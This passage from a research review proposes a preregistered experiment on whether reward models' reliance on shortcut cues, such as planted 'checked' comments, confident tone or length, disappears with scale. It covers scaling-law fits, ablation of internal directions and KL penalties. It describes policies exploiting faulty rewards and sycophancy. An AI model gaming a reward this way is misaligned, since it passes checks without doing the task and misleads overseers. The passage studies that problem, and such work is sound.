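The LMArena result on refusals shows how a fault in the labels becomes a fault in the reward. Many of the refusals that voters rejected were correct responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a model of the same size got 46.2%, with no significant loss on other subjects.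 A larger model trained on the original votes might have just learned the voters' preference better. That would be evidence against convergence only if convergence meant that scale can correct what people say they want.

The result on sustainability is different. About three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that the answers brought up sustainability where it had nothing to do with the question, and the annotators were right to mark them down for irrelevance. But a reward model could fit the same labels by learning to penalise the topic itself, and would then give a low score to a good answer for someone who had asked about sustainability.

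An auditor can tell inherited preferences from added ones by measuring a feature's effect twice on held-out pairs, once in the labels and once in the reward model's predicted probabilities. Suppose formatting raises an answer's chance of winning by 19 points in the labels. If the reward model's predictions also rise by 19 points, it has inherited the preference, but if they rise by 30, it has added 11 points of its own. The auditor should compare probabilities because a count of wins, like skew, doesn't reflect the size of the bonus. Movva and colleagues measured only the labels, and none of the studies of internal features tracked one shortcut across reward models that differed only in size.

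## An experiment that could decide between the two claims

An experiment that decides between convergence and persistence needs six things at once: a true reward that the experimenter knows, pretrained reward models, a range of model sizes, a shortcut of adjustable strength, a policy optimised against the reward, and an intervention inside the network. Researchers have used each of these, and have sometimes combined several. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, trained policies with 4 billion parameters using language-model judges of different sizes. A judge with 14 billion parameters produced the strongest policies, but the experiment had to use another model in place of the true reward.

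| Experiment | True reward known | Pretrained | Size varied | Shortcut manipulated | Policy optimised | Inside examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues, robots | Yes | No | Small networks only | Inputs removed | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues, overoptimisation | Stand-in judge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Stand-in judge | Yes | 0.6 to 4 billion | No | Yes | No |
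| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Stand-in judge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Luo and colleagues, wrong drawer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Reward Bias Substitution*, length penalty | In part | Yes | No | Penalised | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues, WorldPM | In part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with AI judges | No |
| Christian and colleagues, Llama and Gemma | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
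| Yang and colleagues, planted prefix | No | Yes | Not with the prefix | Yes | Not with the prefix | No |
| Moya and colleagues, hotels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Directly, by DPO | No |
| Fein and colleagues, audit | Known answers | Yes | Two sizes | Edited | No | Yes |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No row has all six. Fein and colleagues' audit comes closest, but it covered only two sizes, too few to establish a trend, and did not train a policy on the rewards. Combining rows does not fill the gaps, because a fall in reliance on length in one study may be unrelated to a policy's exploitation of confident tone in another.

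### Programs with comments

The design described here is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. The reward models judge short computer programs. Each prompt describes a task, and each answer is a program with comments, the notes that programmers write for human readers and that the computer ignores. Hidden tests run the program and check its output. The true reward is

T = 4 × share of hidden tests passed

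Tests can score any code a policy writes, even if it is very unlike the training data. Comments also allow exact edits, because rewriting a comment doesn't change the program's behaviour.

The experimenter plants one of three shortcuts in each run: a stock comment saying the author has checked the program, a confident tone throughout the comments, or a large number of comment lines. Answers are limited to 400 tokens, so comments take up room the program may need. Without a limit, a policy could use the shortcut to raise its learned reward without lowering its true reward, and the experiment would not reveal the harm.

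A simulated judge labels each pair by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to T. A program that passes every test therefore beats one that passes none 98% of the time. In a chosen share of pairs, the cue goes to the program with the higher T. The cue depends on T rather than on the noisy label, so its ideal weight is zero.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Base family and size | Qwen2.5 (seven sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion), Llama 3 (five, 1 to 405 billion), Gemma 2 (three, 2 to 27 billion) |
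| Preference pairs | 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million |
| Share of pairs in which the cue marks the better program | 50% (no link), 75%, 90% and 97% |
| Random seed for reward training | At least four per setting |

A full grid takes 720 reward models for each shortcut. Restricting models above 10 billion parameters to 100,000 pairs and to shares of 50% and 90% reduces this to 480 and removes most of the compute-heavy runs. These model families are no longer the newest, and any newer family with as wide a range of sizes could replace them.

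The experiment has to vary both model size and the number of pairs because they may have different effects. Christian and colleagues varied only the number of pairs, and name scaling laws for both size and data as a key next step. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which used robot tasks with confounded features, standard methods soon stopped improving with more comparisons because the extra data contained the same confounding. Large language models might do better, since pretraining could help them use the pairs that contradict the cue.

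Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale, because the most efficient training increases data and parameters together. A smaller series of runs should therefore hold size fixed and start from versions of one base model saved at different points in pretraining. Such versions are public for Pythia and OLMo, two open model families. If reliance also falls with more pretraining, then pretraining explains some of the decline.

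### Measuring reliance, harm and internal use

Reliance is a ratio:

R = average rise in score from adding the cue / average rise in score from a program that fails every test to one that passes them all

An R of 0.05 means that the cue is worth as much as one test in twenty. Because both parts of R come from the same reward model, doubling all the model's scores leaves R unchanged. R keeps the signs of the changes in score, whereas Moya and colleagues' energy squares them. Any random disturbance from the edit would therefore make the energy positive, even in a reward model with no preference for the cue. But R can hide a cue that raises some scores and lowers others, so experimenters should also report energy, next to the energy of a neutral edit such as a comment giving the date.

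The same two starting policies, from different base families, are then trained against every reward model at four strengths of KL penalty. The starting policies stay the same because a larger policy can hack less under the same faulty reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in their outputs. Here, sycophancy would mean comments that flatter the person who asked.

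A policy trained on T itself shows how much the optimiser can achieve. The more useful comparison is with a policy trained on a reward model of the same size, fitted to the same amount of data, but with the cue unrelated to quality in that data. The difference in hidden tests passed is how much the shortcut reduces performance. Experimenters also measure R again on the programs the trained policies write, since it may differ from R on the original pairs.

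To test whether the network uses the cue internally, they find the cue's direction in the network by comparing programs that differ only in the cue. They then remove that direction at several layers and record how much R and accuracy fall. They repeat this with random directions as a control. They also remove the direction that separates working programs from broken ones, to test whether the score depends on that direction or the direction is merely present.

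### Results agreed in advance

Experimenters should publish the rules for reading the results before they train anything. Canale (2026) did this with the same Qwen2.5 models in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registering a plan in advance and then estimating how the training effort needed to correct a fault scales with model size N, as N^α. The exponent α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions, so effort grew more slowly than model size. For sycophancy the exponent was 0.89, and the verdict was undetermined. The rules should therefore include an undetermined outcome, since even a 144-fold range of model sizes may not settle a question.

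| Measure | Counts for convergence | Counts for persistence |
|---|---|---|
| R at the largest size in each family, with the cue on the better program in 90% of pairs | 95% interval wholly below 0.05 in all three families | Interval wholly above 0.05 in at least two |
| R at sizes left out of the curve fit | Matches the forecast of a curve that falls to zero | Lies above it, near the forecast of a curve with a floor over 0.05 |
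| Share of pairs at which the cue starts to outweigh the tests | Rises steadily with size | Stays about the same |
| Shortcut's cost to the policy, in hidden tests passed | Under 2 percentage points at every penalty strength | Over 5 points with the largest reward models |
| Removing the cue's internal direction | Changes the score no more than removing a random one | Removes most of R at every size |

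Any result in between leaves the question undecided. R and the policy's loss decide between the claims, and the other measures help explain the result. If R is small but the policy still loses more than 5 points, the result supports the persistence claim, because that claim is about reliance large enough to matter. The result might also differ between shortcuts, for example if larger models ignore the stock comment but still reward a confident tone.

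A reader could reasonably choose numbers other than 0.05, 2 and 5, as long as defenders of both claims accept them before they see the data.

### From a falling curve to a zero limit

Suppose R falls with every increase in size. To ask where it is heading, one can fit a floor plus a power law:

R(N) = c + A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, c is the floor, and A and α set the height and steepness of the part that shrinks. Under convergence, c is zero, and under persistence, it is large enough to matter. Two invented curves show how similar the two cases can look.

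| Parameters | No floor: 0.40 × N^(−0.3) | Floor of 0.10: 0.10 + 0.30 × N^(−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 70 billion | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.05 | 0.11 |

From 1 to 32 billion parameters, the curves differ by at most 0.015, and the one with the floor is lower for much of that range. A real experimenter has a harder task than distinguishing these two curves, because A and α are unknown and a curve without a floor can be adjusted to fit the data.

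The next table assumes that the curve with the floor is the true one. It gives the largest standard error of R at each size that still allows an 80% chance of rejecting every power law without a floor, at the 5% significance level. The calculation is approximate and assumes that errors are independent and equally large at every size.

| Sizes, in billions of parameters | Largest tolerable standard error |
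|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 | 0.005 |
| 1.5, 7 and 72 (the WorldPM sizes) | 0.007 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 (Qwen2.5) | 0.015 |
| 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 (Llama 3) | 0.016 |

If R varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, four runs per size give an error of 0.015, which is enough for the seven Qwen sizes. The first row would take 36 runs per size. A smaller floor is harder to detect. If the floor were 0.05, as in the curve 0.05 + 0.35 × N^(−0.5), detecting it would take about ten runs at each of the seven Qwen sizes.

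Each public base model comes from a single pretraining run, so repeating the reward training does not average out the variation between pretraining runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 pretrained models and found that a language model's loss can vary by up to 4% between initialisations. They consider five models a safe number for a fit, and prefer adding sizes to adding seeds at one size. Their results, like nearly all published advice on fitting such curves, concern pretraining loss, and reliance may well be noisier.

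The spacing of the model sizes matters as well as their number. The five Llama sizes tolerate about as much error as the seven Qwen sizes because they extend further. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) likewise expect a few well-separated sizes to be more informative than many close ones. When they fitted laws to separate samples of runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied wildly. They conclude that a floor estimate is unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

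They also found that small models are far more sensitive than larger ones to training settings such as the learning rate. They found no clear law when they tried only 4 or 16 settings per size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one. In this experiment, poor tuning could create false evidence for convergence. If badly tuned small reward models relied on the cue more than they needed to, the curve would start too high and seem to fall too steeply. Each size therefore needs its own search for good settings, judged on pairs without the cue so that the search does not select for or against reliance on it.

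A single best-fitting curve can also give false confidence. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an artificial dataset in which two curves both came within 1% of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole band of near-best curves. Their algorithm divides the possible values of c, A and α into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes where that error is too high. If the remaining curves include floors of both 0 and 0.10, the data are not enough to tell which floor is right.

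Both *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommend also checking fitted curves against held-out model sizes. In the invented example, the best curve without a floor, fitted to Qwen models up to 32 billion parameters, forecasts an R of 0.10 at 72 billion and 0.06 at 405 billion, while the true values are 0.14 and 0.11. Experimenters should publish such forecasts before they train the largest reward models. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how far a fitted law can be trusted beyond its data. Only 13 of the papers involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters.

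Even perfect measurements would not fully settle the question, because the formula may be wrong. R might be the sum of several parts that fall at different speeds. A part that shrinks as N^(−0.05) halves only when the model becomes about a million times larger, so in any feasible experiment it looks like a floor, although its limit is zero. Canale proves a related result for sums of power laws: the part with the largest exponent eventually dominates, so fits on small models miss it. For reliance, this means that small models make the fall look faster than it will be at larger sizes. Adding more terms to the formula is impractical. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) explains that fitting several power laws to a narrow range of sizes is badly ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the data cause huge changes in the estimates.

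A flat stretch in a curve doesn't prove that it has reached a permanent floor, because curves can also change direction. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) gives the example of double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern that no simple power law can fit.

The experiment can support a conclusion about the model sizes tested, such as "R is below 0.05 at 405 billion parameters" or "R has stayed near 0.10 since 70 billion". Convergence is harder to confirm because the invented curve without a floor does not reach 0.05 until 1,024 billion parameters. The result at 405 billion would therefore be undecided even if the convergence claim were right about the limit. Larger open models exist, but the largest use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes their size hard to compare with the rest of the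 series.

### Planted cues and natural ones

A sceptic can object that a comment in a program is unlike flattery or a reassuring tone in conversation. Natural shortcuts also tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A reward that favoured short answers could therefore encourage sycophancy even if it did not favour agreement.

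The design weakens this objection by using cues of increasing subtlety, and a second set of reward models could weaken it further. These would start from the same base models but learn from ordinary human preferences, and auditors would edit natural attributes, such as hedging, in the answers they score. If the base models that rely least on planted cues also rely least on natural ones, planted cues are a reasonable substitute for natural ones. If reliance on planted cues is unrelated to reliance on natural ones, the main result applies only to programs with comments.

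### Who decides which features are relevant

In the program task, the experimenter stipulates that tests are relevant and comments are not. Many programmers would disagree, since a clear comment makes code easier to maintain. The experiment can show whether a reward follows a standard, but not whether the standard is good.

For natural attributes, somebody has to decide which ones count as shortcuts, and preference data alone cannot settle that. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that estimates of reliance depend on who supplies the labels and can differ between human and AI judges. Its own definition of a shortcut, which length often fails to meet, is cautious. It rarely includes a legitimate feature, but it misses some real shortcuts.

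Before any reward model scores the answers, researchers could show panels from several groups pairs of answers that differ in one attribute. The panels would discuss each pair and say whether the difference is a reason to prefer either answer. An attribute is a shortcut if at least nine in ten members of every group say no, relevant if at least nine in ten members of every group say yes, and contested otherwise. Results about contested attributes should not count for either claim.

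Results for attributes that users disagree about still need to be reported separately for each group of users. Suppose half of all users would score a hedged answer 0.2 points higher than a direct one, and the other half would score it 0.2 points lower. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would give hedging a weight near zero. That is the weight expected of a model free of shortcuts, but it would match nobody's preferences. Christian and colleagues' finding about "freedom" and "love" is also relevant here.

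This procedure only partly answers the objection. A human-relevant feature is one that people would endorse on reflection, and an afternoon's discussion allows only limited reflection. Different panels might also sort the attributes differently, so a reward model could count as converging under one panel's list but not under another's.

### Labels that contain the shortcut

If the people who supply the labels reward agreement, a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly will reward it too, as Shapira and colleagues showed. The main part of the design excludes this labeler bias by drawing every label from T. A second set of runs should add a known amount of bias. In these runs, the cue appears on one randomly chosen program in each pair, and the simulated judge adds 0.4 points to that program's score. A perfect model of these labels has an R of 0.4 / 4 = 0.10.

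In these runs, any reliance above 0.10 is reliance the reward model has added, and a value below 0.10 would mean that pretraining had partly corrected the labels. The runs also test the curve fitting, because the experimenter knows the height of the floor. An analysis that cannot recover 0.10 here is unlikely to find an unknown floor in the main data.

Adding ties provides a useful comparison, and the ties can be exact here because each can pair the same program with and without the cue. If adding them brings R close to zero at every size, then even the small models were able to ignore the cue, but the original labels provided too little training signal for them to do so.

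The design answers the part of the objection about cause, because it separates a preference the model inherited from one it added. But an inherited preference can still be wrong. If larger models settled at 0.10, they would have converged on the labels, and the reward would still be faulty for people who care about working programs.

### Small reliance under strong optimisation

An R just under 0.05 would pass the test on pairs, but a policy may still exploit the cue. If the learned score has the same scale as T, the cue adds 0.2 points to it, and optimisation multiplies the odds that a program uses the cue by exp(0.2/β). If one program in 1,000 had the cue before training, those odds would go from 1/999 to exp(0.2/β)/999.

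| KL penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Share of programs with the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 96% |

The same reliance is harmless under a strong penalty but dominates the policy's output under a weak one, because its effect depends on the ratio of R to β. To keep the multiplier at 2.7 when β is 0.02, R would have to be 0.005, a tenth of the threshold.

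*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simplified network whose reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. Even after the network has found the right direction, lowering β lets the policy gain more from the reward but also makes the network's remaining errors more harmful. The paper's bounds therefore give a range of acceptable values of β, which shrinks when an imperfect reward model is also used to choose which cases to emphasise in training.

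Testing four penalty strengths answers the objection within the range tested, but only partly answers it beyond that range. Developers who optimise harder than the weakest tested penalty allows would need a smaller R, and nobody could measure an R of 0.005 reliably with errors of 0.015. They would get better evidence from the policy's own programs, provided somebody runs the hidden tests on enough of them to notice a rare failure before training makes it common.
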